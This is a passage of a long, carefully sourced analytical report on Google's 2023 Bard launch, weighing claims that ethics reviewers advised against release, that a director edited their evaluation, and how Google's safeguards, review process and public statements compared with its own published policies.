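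This source warrants caution. Fox Business published the interview after the backlash against Gemini's image generator in February 2024, and the article uses the name Gemini for both that product and Bard a year earlier, so it isn't always clear which launch a complaint concerns. The former employee referred to the risk assessment "we were using", which suggests a job in or near the review process. Fox Business didn't say what the job was, or whether this person had read the Bard evaluation or only heard about it.

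Google told Fox Business that these were "old claims" reflecting "a single former employee's view", and that they misrepresented how it launches AI products. The claims about the evaluation were old, as two news organisations had reported them in April 2023. But that earlier reporting casts doubt on whether they were one person's view, unless the same person was behind all three reports. Google's general statement about how it launches products also doesn't address the charge that Gennai edited a document.

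In March 2025, Wired reported in an article on Google's attempt to catch up with OpenAI that Google had shortened Bard's review and overruled concerns people had flagged. A shorter review makes both sides of the dispute more plausible, because hurried reviewers are more likely to make mistakes that a director has to correct, and a hurried company is more likely to override a sound warning.

Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking launches had recommended against releasing Bard. This reply was more specific than the one it had given Fox Business.

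| Account | Type of sourcing | The recommendation | The edit | The final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, April 2023 | Anonymous sources, among 15 current and former Google and Microsoft workers | Two reviewers recommended blocking the release | Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks | Google went ahead |
| Bloomberg, April 2023 | Anonymous sources, among 18 current and former Google workers | The evaluation found Bard not ready because it could cause harm | Gennai overruled the evaluation | Google opened Bard soon afterwards as an experiment |
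| Gennai, April 2023 | Named statements to both outlets | Reviewers of an experiment were not meant to advise on whether to proceed | She corrected wrong assumptions and added risks | Senior leaders approved a limited launch with conditions |
| Fox Business, 2024 | One anonymous former employee | Reviewers called Bard unsafe and said not to turn it on | Gennai edited the reviewers' responses | Gennai passed the product up to leadership |
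| Google to Fox Business, 2024 | Unnamed spokesperson | Old claims from a single former employee | No specific answer | No specific answer |
| Wired, March 2025 | Interviews with current and former employees | People flagged concerns during a shortened review | Google overruled the concerns | Google went ahead |
| Google to Wired, 2025 | Company statement | No team with a role in approving or blocking launches recommended against it | No specific answer | No specific answer |

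There are three separate questions: whether the reviewers advised against the launch, whether they had the authority to do so, and who made the decision. The evidence is better for some than for others.

### Whether the reviewers advised against the launch

They very probably did. The Times, Bloomberg and Fox Business all reported it, and Gennai's defence seems to take it for granted.

The agreement between the three outlets is weaker evidence than it appears, because their anonymous sources may overlap. The Responsible Innovation team was small, and only a few people are likely to have seen the evaluation before Gennai changed it. The same person could have spoken to the Times in early April, Bloomberg two weeks later and Fox News Digital the following year.

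Reports from three outlets are much stronger evidence if their sources are independent. If a reader starts with even odds that the story is true, and thinks a source would be four times as likely to tell it if it were true as if it were false, one source raises the probability to 80%. Three independent sources raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If one person spoke to all three outlets, the probability should stay at 80%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Gennai's replies are the best confirmation available. She knew what had happened without relying on the outlets' sources, and she had good reason to deny the story if it was false.

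The strength of the advice is less certain. The Times described a recommendation to block the release, while Bloomberg reported a finding that Bard was not ready. Those could be the same advice in different words, in which case it meant "not yet". The former employee's version, that Google should not turn Bard on, sounds more absolute.

In the 2022 post, Google listed three possible results of a review: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and "non-approval". The reviewers seem to have wanted non-approval, but senior leaders chose approval with conditions. If the reviewers had asked for a delay until Google fixed certain faults, and the conditions required those fixes, the leaders followed much of the advice. If the reviewers thought no filter or warning available in March could make Bard safe enough, the leaders rejected their advice.

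### Whether they had the authority to

Gennai's reply to the Times implies that the people reviewing an experiment were responsible only for describing its risks, and could neither recommend against a launch nor stop one. Most of what Google had published about its reviews describes reviewers as having more authority than that.

The reviews had a wide scope from the beginning and could change work that was still far from becoming a product. In December 2018 Kent Walker, then senior vice president of global affairs, announced a formal structure to assess new "projects, products and deals", according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Some of the first reviews had led Google to modify its research on visual speech recognition, which uses images of people speaking to identify what they are saying.

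According to Google's undated one-page summary of the process, reviewers could decide whether to pursue an application. The 2022 post also allowed for rejection, since it included a category for non-approval. Neither document made an exception for experiments, although Google cautioned that "each review is unique".

The 2022 progress report is more favourable to Gennai, since it describes reviewers as giving "launch guidance". But two of its examples count against her. Google called the LaMDA demonstrations on AI Test Kitchen "experimental", yet it still put the site through review and listed it among its "AI launches". Reviewers' concerns restricted even the first internal tests of Imagen.

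Gennai knew the report well. *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023) presented it to the public on 11 January 2023 as Google's most comprehensive account so far of how the company put its AI Principles into practice. About two months later, by her account, the reviewers of Google's most prominent AI product were not supposed to advise on whether to launch it.

Gennai's position would be more reasonable if everyone expected Bard to go to the Advanced Technology Review Council. In the 2022 post, Google explained that the council reviewed new applications that might affect several product areas, and that its members "make the final decision". Bard was built on a model that Google also wanted to use elsewhere, and it had obvious consequences for the search engine. If council review was expected, Gennai may have thought her team's job was to give the executives a full list of risks and leave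 the conclusion to them.

Some organisations do divide the work this way, because advisers who have already recommended an answer may slant the facts to support it. But the division only works if the advisers know about it beforehand. The two reviewers wrote a recommendation, which suggests either that nobody had told them not to or that they thought the danger serious enough to ignore the rule. Gennai's reply doesn't make clear who set the rule or when. The rule would support her if it existed in February, but it would look like an excuse for removing advice she didn't want to send if she first stated it after reading the evaluation.

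Another argument that the review team had limited authority is that reviews were largely voluntary. Bard was one of more than 500 projects that the team reviewed in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, but most product teams did not have to seek its guidance. The former employee similarly told Fox Business that reviewers could ask to test a product in development, but the product's team could refuse.

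That argument is weaker for Bard than for most products, because the council's 2021 decision on language models made a review compulsory. However, a compulsory review does not necessarily mean that a product has to pass it.

Google described the process in softer terms in its report for 2023. It wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects and that the process offered "tailored guidance" as one of several checks before launch, along with technical safety tests and privacy and security reviews. This is consistent with reviewers advising and others deciding. But Google published that report after the dispute over Bard, so it is weaker evidence of the rules in March 2023 than what the company wrote in 2022.

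The reviewers probably had the right to recommend against the launch, at least under the process Google had described publicly. They almost certainly did not have the final say, because even on the reading of the documents most favorable to them, a product as important as Bard would have gone to senior executives.

### Who decided

In both of the opposing accounts, senior leaders decided to launch Bard. Gennai said that she escalated the analysis and the leaders approved the launch. The former employee, who accused her of editing the evaluation, also said that she pushed the product up to leadership. Bloomberg's word "overruled" can leave the impression that Gennai released Bard on her own authority, but neither person said she did.

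The group was probably the Advanced Technology Review Council. Gennai described leaders in product, research and business, the three areas from which Google drew the council. But her statement to Bloomberg, as reported, does not name the council, and Google could have assembled another group of executives from the same areas. If it was the council, Walker had already told its members that releasing AI products was a company priority.

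They would also have found it hard to refuse. Pichai had already announced Bard by the time the evaluation reached them, so refusing would have meant withdrawing a public promise while Microsoft's chatbot was already in use. They could more easily argue about the date, the number of users and the warnings, and a limited launch with conditions would be an expected result of that discussion.

Gennai still had considerable influence because she controlled the summary that the committee of busy executives depended on. If the version they received had no recommendation and milder ratings, her editing could have affected the outcome even though she didn't make the decision. But if they knew about the reviewers' objections and approved Bard anyway, her changes made little difference and the responsibility is theirs. She said the decision was not "solely" hers, which implies that she had some share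 in it, but she did not say how much.

### Google's 2025 statement

Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking launches had recommended against Bard. This statement is narrower than it sounds, because Google did not deny that individual reviewers had advised against Bard. It would be false only if the Responsible Innovation team had such a role and the advice of its two reviewers counted as the team's.

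Google could deny either one. If the team only gave guidance and had no role in approving or blocking launches, its members' objections, however strong, would not make the statement untrue. Gennai argued in 2023 that the reviewers of an experiment were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, which would also mean that the team had no such role, at least for Bard.

The statement could also be true because of the edit, even if the team did have a role. If its two reviewers recommended blocking the release in a draft, and their director removed that recommendation before sending the evaluation to the leaders, then the team as a body never recommended against the launch. Google could then truthfully say it had received no such recommendation, even though the Times's account was correct.

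So the statement doesn't contradict the reports from 2023. It may also be a straightforward description of a process in which other groups, such as those responsible for privacy, security or technical safety, had to approve Bard and did. Their approval would be evidence that the product met Google's requirements in those areas, but not evidence of what the two ethics reviewers had written.

Google's defence may be that the Responsible Innovation team had no role in approving launches, but in a 2022 post the company told the public that AI Principles reviews could end in non-approval, and presented them as a central part of how it kept its products safe. A reader of that post would reasonably have assumed that the reviewers could at least formally object to a chatbot for the general public. The safeguard was weaker than Google had made it sound unless they could object, in which case the accuracy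 of the statement to Wired depends on what happened to their objection.

### The missing documents

Neither version of the evaluation is public. Comparing the two could settle much of the dispute, including whether Gennai's corrections were fair, which readers can't judge from her statements or those of her anonymous critics. The reviewers' draft would show whether they recommended blocking Bard or delaying it, and what harms they feared. Gennai's version would show which assumptions she corrected, how many risks she added and whether she lowered the ratings of existing risks.

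The two versions would not show what the senior leaders knew, since the reviewers' advice could have reached them by another route. Finding that out would require the message Gennai sent with the analysis, or the notes of the meeting where the leaders approved the launch. The instructions the reviewers received before they started would be just as useful. If Google told them to list risks and make no recommendation, Gennai removed something that should not have been there, but if it asked for a recommendation, she removed part of what it had requested.

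## What ethics staff say they were told

By the time the two reviewers advised against releasing Bard, Google's leaders had made it clear that they wanted AI products out quickly. The best evidence is a recording of Gennai telling her staff about a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who considered sensitive AI projects. At the meeting, which took place after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI, according to the New York Times article in Communications Today.

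Gennai told her staff that Walker was "talking at" the executives and "telling them, 'This is the company priority.'" She quoted him as adding, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." By her account, he told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

The Times reviewed the recording, but in it Gennai was recalling Walker's words from memory. "Let's get in line" could be an order to stop arguing or a call to agree on a plan, especially as it came straight after a question about people's concerns. The Times printed only a few sentences and no account from Walker. But Gennai was at the meeting, and as a director who later defended the launch, she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure.

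Walker was also an awkward person for her team to ignore, because he had announced Google's AI review structure himself.

Her staff had already written about their concerns that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale.

### The readiness scores

In December 2022 Gennai called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation team and suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Bloomberg's article in Insurance Journal reports that Google scored its products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for the public. Products still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety. Gennai said Google might not have time to wait for perfection in others, such as "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. She doubted that fairness had to reach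 99%. "On 'fairness,' we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said.

The explanation that this meant enough for a launch is Bloomberg's paraphrase. The "or something" makes the figure sound like a rough guess rather than a new rule. Bloomberg didn't report that Google adopted the figure or that anyone applied it to Bard, which Google had not yet announced. It also didn't say whether the quotation came from a recording, notes or somebody's memory.

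Nobody outside Google knows how the company calculated the scores, and 85% could mean very different things.

The percentage could be the share of test answers that passed. Google had used a similar method on LaMDA, the model underneath Bard (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Researchers there took 1,458 turns of conversation in which people had tried to provoke bad answers, and had the model write the next reply to each. Three paid raters checked each reply against a list of safety objectives, some of which concerned unfair bias. A reply scored 1 if at least two of the three found no violation of each objective, and 0 otherwise. On that test, a score of 85% would mean that about 219 replies failed.

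Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of this number. It combines many objectives, and a mildly offensive reply counts the same as a vicious one. It can also miss bias. A model that hardly ever describes a woman as a chief executive could score 100% and still be biased, because each of its stories about management may be unobjectionable on its own. Nothing connects this method to the scores Gennai was discussing, but any score based on one answer at a time could miss bias in the same way.

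A fairness score could instead compare groups of people. Suppose testers ask 1,000 questions about each of two ethnic groups, and the chatbot answers acceptably in 950 cases for the first and 760 for the second. Overall, 1,710 of the 2,000 answers are acceptable, or 85.5%, but the second group's success rate is 80% of the first's (0.76 ÷ 0.95). These invented numbers show that both of Gennai's figures could describe the same product, with very different implications for people in the second group.

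The score could also come from a checklist. In its 2022 progress report, Google described a questionnaire, introduced that June, that measured how far a product team had adopted recommended practices for responsible AI. A team that scored 85% on a similar questionnaire might only be behind on its documentation.

Gennai's remark is good evidence that she was prepared to accept a lower standard on bias, but it doesn't show much about how much more bias users would have met. Even the 100% threshold for child safety is only as strict as the test used. A product that fails about three times in 1,000 could still pass all of 1,000 independent test questions, and that wouldn't be surprising.

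Google had reason to know that a percentage was a poor measure of this kind of harm. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". The mistake would have barely changed an average over millions of photographs, but it was one of the company's worst embarrassments. Three years later Google said it had removed the search terms "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" without fixing the underlying technology. Early prototypes of Bard also produced racial stereotypes, which Android Authority, summarising Wired's 2025 article, described as "comically bad".

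### The instruction not to get in the way

Current and former workers told Bloomberg that Google had instructed the staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of generative AI tools in development or try to kill them. This is the most serious claim, but also the least well sourced. Bloomberg didn't report who gave the instruction, when, or whether the people describing it had heard it themselves. No written order has become public.

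Bloomberg paraphrased the instruction. Schoon's 9to5Google headline put "not to get in the way" in quotation marks, which makes the paraphrase look like the instruction's actual wording.

The Times obtained a much more direct email written by Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Neither the newspaper nor the news agency published a comparable message from Google.

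The claim may also overlap with the other two accounts. Walker told the council that releases were the priority. Gennai repeated this to her staff and separately told them to expect compromises. Someone who heard all this might reasonably tell a reporter that management had told them not to get in the way. In that case, the recording would support the claim, but there would have been no separate order. Managers may also have given blunter instructions in unrecorded conversations.

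The reviewers' behaviour in March 2023 is some evidence against a strict order not to try to kill products. They recommended blocking Bard, so either they hadn't received such an order or they didn't feel bound by it. But Gennai later said that reviewers of an experiment were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, which closely resembles a milder version of the same instruction.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, told Bloomberg that "even if there aren't firm directives" to stop ethical work, people doing it felt unsupported and would probably do it less well. She had left Google two years earlier and was presumably relying on what former colleagues told her. Although she was one of the company's best-known critics, she didn't claim that staff had been ordered to stop.

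### Gebru and Mitchell

More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the departures of Mitchell and her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had been a turning point. The two led a research team that was separate from Gennai's group of product reviewers. The dispute that led to their departures began in late 2020 with a paper on language models.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft in which Gebru and her co-authors warned about the energy that large models consume, training data too large for anyone to check, and research money going to systems that manipulate language without understanding it. They also warned that such models imitate human writing so well that people could easily use them to mislead others. Bard's testers made a similar complaint two years later, although the draft emphasised deliberate misuse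 more.

Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google's executives demanded that Gebru withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Emails printed in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* give two accounts of what was wrong with it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared it a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and had then learned at a meeting called with a few hours' notice that she must retract it. She wrote that managers wouldn't tell her who had objected, but that one could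 read her the feedback from a confidential document.

Dean may well be right about the timing, but his complaint about the literature is harder to accept. The paper had 128 references. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Gebru's email was mainly about how Google treated women and Black employees, and in it she told colleagues to stop writing documents on diversity because doing so made no difference. She had also set conditions for staying at Google. The company said it would not meet them and accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

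Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Google said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data from its network. Mitchell said she had used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google and Mitchell seem to have been describing the same act, but they disagreed about whether it was misconduct or an attempt to document discrimination.

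These departures help explain why reviewers might have treated a hint as an order, though they aren't evidence of what managers told reviewers in the winter before Bard. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later joined the research institute Gebru founded, told Bloomberg that "it was a scary time" for the people who stayed. She said an ethics researcher's job was to say when something wasn't ready for the public, "and so you are slowing down the process". Another former employee said that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work", and that asking to do it had affected the employee's own performance review.

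Google wrote in its 2021 report that it had since made its research review more consistent and transparent and appointed human resources specialists to look at some sensitive departures.

### El-Mhamdi's paper

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a part-time research scientist at Google and a professor at the École Polytechnique in France, left the company in February 2023, the month it announced Bard. He told the Times that "research censorship" was one reason he left.

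The paper at issue is about security. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that a very large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. To be accurate it has to memorise a great deal of text that internet users wrote, some of it private and some of it planted by people who want to corrupt the model. Part of the argument is statistical. Engineers train a model by repeatedly calculating which way to adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it. If the model has *d* parameters and one honest user supplies *m* examples, with a random spread of σ in each parameter, the adjustment calculated from that user's data will typically miss the true average by about

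σ√(d/m).

For a trillion parameters and 10,000 examples, that comes to 10,000σ. Honest users' data therefore differ so much that a saboteur's data hardly stand out. Engineers can limit how much any one user affects the model, which also protects privacy, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this makes the model less accurate.

The Times reported that Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish the paper. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, he refused to make them, and he released it through his university. Bloomberg gave a milder account, in which Google questioned his taking part in the research under its name and he offered to drop the affiliation so that he wouldn't have to defend the work internally. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher who expects a long dispute with reviewers may offer to leave his employer's name off. The published paper lists no Google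 affiliation for him.

The public version of the paper ends with a call for a moratorium on the "premature and rushed" deployment of large models, which a company about to launch one would have reason to oppose. But that version also mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the group must have revised the paper after El-Mhamdi left Google. The call may not have been in the draft that Google's reviewers saw.

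His experience supports the claim that Google was uncomfortable with its own researchers criticizing large models. It is less relevant to Bard's reviewers, who were writing a confidential document for executives rather than a public paper. According to the Times, an executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy violations, so the company was apparently willing to discuss the problem in private.

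### Staff cuts and limits on discussion

In February 2021, after Gebru's departure, Google put its responsible AI researchers under one executive, Marian Croak. That May, she announced Google would double the group to 200 people. A year later, former team member Alex Hanna said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said the teams were still growing, but Google declined to give numbers.

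Bloomberg reported that "the team working on responsible AI" lost at least three people in Google's January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. It isn't clear whether this means Gennai's group or Croak's much larger one. Three people would be 10% of the 30 or so that Wired later counted in Gennai's team, compared with a company-wide cut of 6%. Croak's group must have had about 100 people when she promised to double it, so three would be 3% at most. Losing a senior manager weeks before the Bard review would matter more in the smaller team. Nothing in Bloomberg's article suggests that Google singled out people who had objected to its products.

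Employees also told Bloomberg that it had become harder for ordinary staff to find out what was going on, because Google kept the teams building AI features separate from one another. Several employees saw the new rules for mailing lists and internal channels as a way to police speech. Ethics staff said speaking up had become futile.

The restrictions can't have been very effective as censorship, because in the same months thousands of employees read a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and staff asked Pichai hostile questions at a company meeting. Ethics staff probably felt futile more than censored, since people could still object but didn't expect it to change anything.

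Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager, said that "AI ethics has taken a back seat." She helped organise the employee walkouts of 2018 and had since become president of the Signal Foundation, which supports private messaging. She had left Google by the time it was preparing Bard, so her comment is an informed outsider's judgment of the company's priorities, not testimony about what anybody told the reviewers.

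### The case for moving faster

Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told Bloomberg that the company was "continuing to invest" in the teams that applied its AI Principles. He told the Times that Google used those principles and its internal governance to share AI advances responsibly. Neither statement addresses the alleged instruction to those teams not to block a product.

Some people thought the pressure had helped Google. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on its chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the code red and from OpenAI's competition. Google had developed much of the underlying technology but let a start-up turn it into a product first. Another former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers found it so hard to get access to the company's most advanced models that they often tested ideas on other companies' models instead. Easier access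 would not necessarily make a product less safe, and might make it safer, since more engineers would see its faults.

The LaMDA research partly supports Pichai's argument that public feedback would improve Bard. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most of the people they asked to break the model discovered common problems but not rare ones, though rare errors could have severe consequences. Millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers won't. But this supports adding testers as much as launching publicly, and Google already had tens of thousands of people trying Bard.

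The people building Bard also received a mixed message. Sissie Hsiao, who led the team, later told Wired that Google had asked for "quality over speed, but fast", as Quartz reported. That left open what to do if quality took longer than the schedule allowed.

### An order, a new attitude to risk, or lost influence

Critics of the launch often confuse three charges: that Google ordered its ethics staff to stop objecting, that it decided to accept more risk, and that objections no longer had much effect. Ethics staff could experience any of these as being told to get out of the way. A company may openly decide to take more risk, but an order to keep quiet would deprive the people making that decision of the information they need.

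The evidence that Google accepted more risk is strong. In its 2022 report, Google wrote that the review council had considered LaMDA twice that year and had prioritized testing and guardrails over a fast release. After ChatGPT appeared, Walker told the same council to fast-track AI projects, and Gennai told her staff that a lower score on fairness might be acceptable. In January 2023, the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take and find ways for AI teams to review their own work. Google presented the cautious 2022 report to the public that same month, when its leaders were already changing the policy it described.

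Ethics staff had also lost influence, and the loss began before ChatGPT. Reviews were already mostly voluntary in 2022. That year Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, told Tech Brew that his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve their products. If they failed, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product". He still thought Google was heading in the right direction. Gennai's team had more power than Lemoine's, since it had helped keep an image generator off the market in 2022, and the change over the winter was probably larger for that team.

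Ethics staff may have been ordered to stop objecting, but this is unproven. The claim rests on Bloomberg's paraphrase of unnamed workers. In Gennai's recording, the firmest piece of evidence, Walker asks executives for their concerns and some of them insist on safety standards. A written instruction, or a named reviewer who heard the order, would make the claim considerably stronger.

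## What Google's own documents say about the launch

No written instruction to Google's ethics staff has become public, but the company published several accounts of Bard's risks and safeguards. Hsiao and Collins wrote the launch post of 21 March 2023. James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote a longer overview, which Google had revised by October. *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023) described the company's precautions to a US Senate forum on AI on 1 November. Google published its AI Principles report for 2023 at the end of the year, with an appendix containing a "system card", a summary of a product's abilities, limits and safeguards.

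The launch post is the most reliable source on the version of Bard that people first used. By November Bard ran on a different model, PaLM 2, and the system card covers a third, Gemini Pro, which arrived in December. Google dated Bard's initial launch to May in one passage of the report, so some of the safeguards it listed may have been added after March.

### The safeguards

The launch post's example of a guardrail was a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation. According to Doshi, Google said the cap was meant to protect quality and accuracy and to keep people from treating Bard as a person. A chatbot builds each answer on the conversation so far, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. If each answer had a 5% chance of introducing such a mistake (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 23% after five answers and 64% after twenty. A cap therefore helps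 with conversations that go wrong gradually, but not with a dangerous answer to a diver's first question.

New users saw a pop-up stating that "Bard will not always get it right" and might give "inaccurate or inappropriate responses", AppleInsider reported, and another notice appeared under the text box. Bard's FAQ page told users to double-check its answers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. These warnings were the same for a packing list as for a dive plan, so they didn't help users tell which answers could hurt them. By December, Bard's privacy notice more specifically told people not to rely on it for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. But few people look for safety warnings in a privacy notice, and an amateur planning a dive may not think of it as asking for professional advice.

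Users could act on the warnings by clicking the "Google it" button, which suggested search queries related to the answer and opened Google Search in a new tab. A user could soon have found the ZZ plant's real name there, but only after suspecting a mistake, and Bard's mistakes were convincing. Elias reported that Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, said at the company meeting in March that his team would also try "relaying to users our confidence". If that had worked, it would have shown people which answers most needed checking. Hsiao and Collins did not list it among the features at launch.

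Google had also built in filters for content such as hate speech and bias, according to CBS News' *The AI revolution*. Such a filter is often a classifier, a second program that scores a question or answer for forbidden content and blocks it if the score is too high. A classifier might have caught some of the racial stereotypes that early prototypes produced. Bad diving advice is much harder to catch because the wording is polite, the activity is legal, and only someone who knows the right ascent rate would see the error.

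Google's content policy for generative AI had the same gap. It banned material that "facilitates, promotes, or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities", which describes instructions for making a weapon better than it describes a wrong answer to an innocent question. A separate guideline on misinformation called for answers based on "authoritative, consensus facts". That would cover diving advice, but a guideline doesn't give the system a way to check whether an answer is true.

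Human feedback could catch errors that no filter recognised. Users could give an answer a thumbs-down, and by December they could mark it as unsafe or factually wrong. Feedback works best for mistakes that users notice, because someone who believes a false answer may well give it a thumbs-up, which counts in favour of the error.

The remaining safeguard limited how Bard talked about itself. Doshi told the Senate that Google had tested for answers that people could mistake for a person's and had then restricted Bard's "I" statements. The restriction addressed a concern that Gennai's staff had raised about chatbots in general, that users might become emotionally attached to them. In February, Google had asked employees to rewrite Bard's answers in the first person without suggesting feelings, which was difficult because people who write "I" very often go on to mention how they feel.

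A few weeks after the launch, the restriction was either not yet in place or not very effective. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 16 April, a reporter asked Bard why it helped people, and it answered "Because it makes me happy", according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. For a later product that put AI answers into Search, Google trained the models not to present a persona at all.

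### The experiment label

Hsiao and Collins introduced Bard as "an early experiment", and the launch post showed a pop-up with the same word. Pichai had told employees at the March meeting that Google would make clear that the product was experimental. According to Insurance Journal, employees told Bloomberg that by December 2022 Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products as long as the company called them "experiments".

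The claim about motive is anonymous, and Bloomberg named no leader who had said it. It is still plausible, but it doesn't make the label dishonest. Bard was unfinished, and a company can give an accurate warning partly for its own benefit. Without the label, users would have trusted Bard's wrong answers more.

When *60 Minutes* asked Pichai whether Bard was safe for society, he said he thought so, given that Google had launched it "as an experiment in a limited way". Limiting access and calling the product an experiment are separate precautions that work differently. Limiting access reduces the frequency in Google's formula for risk, because fewer people ask dangerous questions. The experiment label may persuade some users to check an answer or not to ask, but it doesn't make a wrong ascent rate any less dangerous.

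Google also lifted the limits on Bard's release before it stopped calling Bard an experiment. It expanded Bard to 40 languages in July, yet Doshi was still calling it "our experiment" in November. By December the version with Gemini Pro was available in more than 170 countries and territories, and Google's system card described it as a "conversational AI service". Pichai's answer in April depended on the release being small, so it does not apply to the much larger release that followed.

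Inside Google, calling Bard an experiment may even have increased the risk. Gennai argued that the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. If so, the label Google used to warn the public about mistakes was also a reason to ask less of its reviewers. That might be acceptable for a trial with a few hundred informed volunteers, but Google was about to open Bard to the public.

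### "Bard is not search"

Google's executives also tried to limit what people would use Bard for. At the March meeting, after Krawczyk told employees that Bard was not search, Elizabeth Reid, the vice president of engineering for search, agreed that the two were "really separate". Several employees told CNBC that the executives' inconsistent answers had confused them. Google had announced in February that it would bring its latest AI into its products, "starting with Search".

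The two positions are compatible, since Google could put language models into Search and still offer Bard as something other than search. Krawczyk's distinction was also technically sound, because Bard generated its answers with a language model instead of finding pages that contained them. But Google kept inviting the kind of questions people ask a search engine. Hsiao and Collins suggested having Bard explain quantum physics. Manyika, a Google senior vice president, asked it about inflation on *60 Minutes*, and it wrote an essay and recommended five books. The programme's staff checked days later and found that none of the books existed.

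In the same interview, Pichai accepted that hallucinations were expected. He called the technology a "black box" and said that its developers couldn't always tell why a model had got something wrong. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) describes this as an attempt to act responsibly by being open about the technology's faults. Pichai added that Google was holding back more capable versions until it had better safety layers. He also said that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists needed to be involved in developing AI. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's own ethics staff felt ignored.

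Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google in Britain, told the BBC in July that Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information", and encouraged people to check its answers with Google's search engine. Prakash (2023) pointed out in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard* that Google acknowledged "occasional imperfections" on Bard's homepage but left out her advice to cross-check. Weinstein considered Bard better suited to solving problems together and coming up with ideas, according to TechRadar's *Google Bard content should be fact-checked, recommends current Google VP*.

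Her description is close to the objection employees had raised at the March meeting. The executives' remarks therefore confirm the complaint that Bard was unreliable but don't address the complaint that it was dangerous. Weinstein told people not to rely on Bard for specific information, which is different from making Bard refuse to give such information when a wrong answer could kill someone.

### Whether reviews were compulsory

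Google's documents seem to contradict its employees on how many products had an ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and delicate areas such as biometrics, identity features and children, for which Gennai's team conducted a mandatory review. In its report for 2023, Google wrote that it conducted AI Principles reviews "for all generative AI projects" and had completed more than 500 that year. Google's undated web page *AI Governance reviews and operations* describes a central team dedicated to ethical reviews of new AI before launch.

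Timing explains much of this, since the employees were describing the system in April and Google published its report at the end of the year. Google's earlier wording supports the employees. In a 2022 post, Google wrote that a team "can request" a review before a launch, and in that year's progress report it described researchers who had "applied for" one. Doshi told the Senate that Google had since "significantly expanded" its reviews of early AI projects. Most likely, a mostly voluntary system became a general one for generative AI during 2023, although Google didn't give a date for the change.

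The two sides were also counting different things. The employees meant all of Google's products and features, most of which had nothing to do with generative AI, so both statements could have been true. A formally voluntary system can also cover every project if each team knows it is expected to ask.

Google seems to have changed what it counts as a "review". In the 2022 post, it mentioned "thousands" of reviews since 2019, so at least 2,000. Its report for 2023 gave a total of more than 500, over double the previous year's, which puts 2022 at roughly 250 or fewer. If both figures counted the same thing, Google must have completed about 1,750 reviews from 2019 to 2021, or nearly 600 a year, which is more than it seems to have completed in 2023 after doubling its output. More likely, the older figure included shorter consultations. The newer one may include them too, since Google described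 a company-wide process that checked early designs against the law and the AI Principles. A brief check and several weeks of testing could each count as one review, so the 2023 total is weak evidence of how thorough the reviews were.

Google and its critics agree that reviewers examined Bard. The council's 2021 decision on language models had required that review.

### What Google left out

The system card contains Google's fullest published account of the Bard review. Google wrote that its AI Principles team assessed the risks, and that the team's recommendations led to more testing by employees and more adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. The extra tests covered safety, accountability and inclusion, and took place before the first public release. Google didn't mention that any reviewer had opposed that release.

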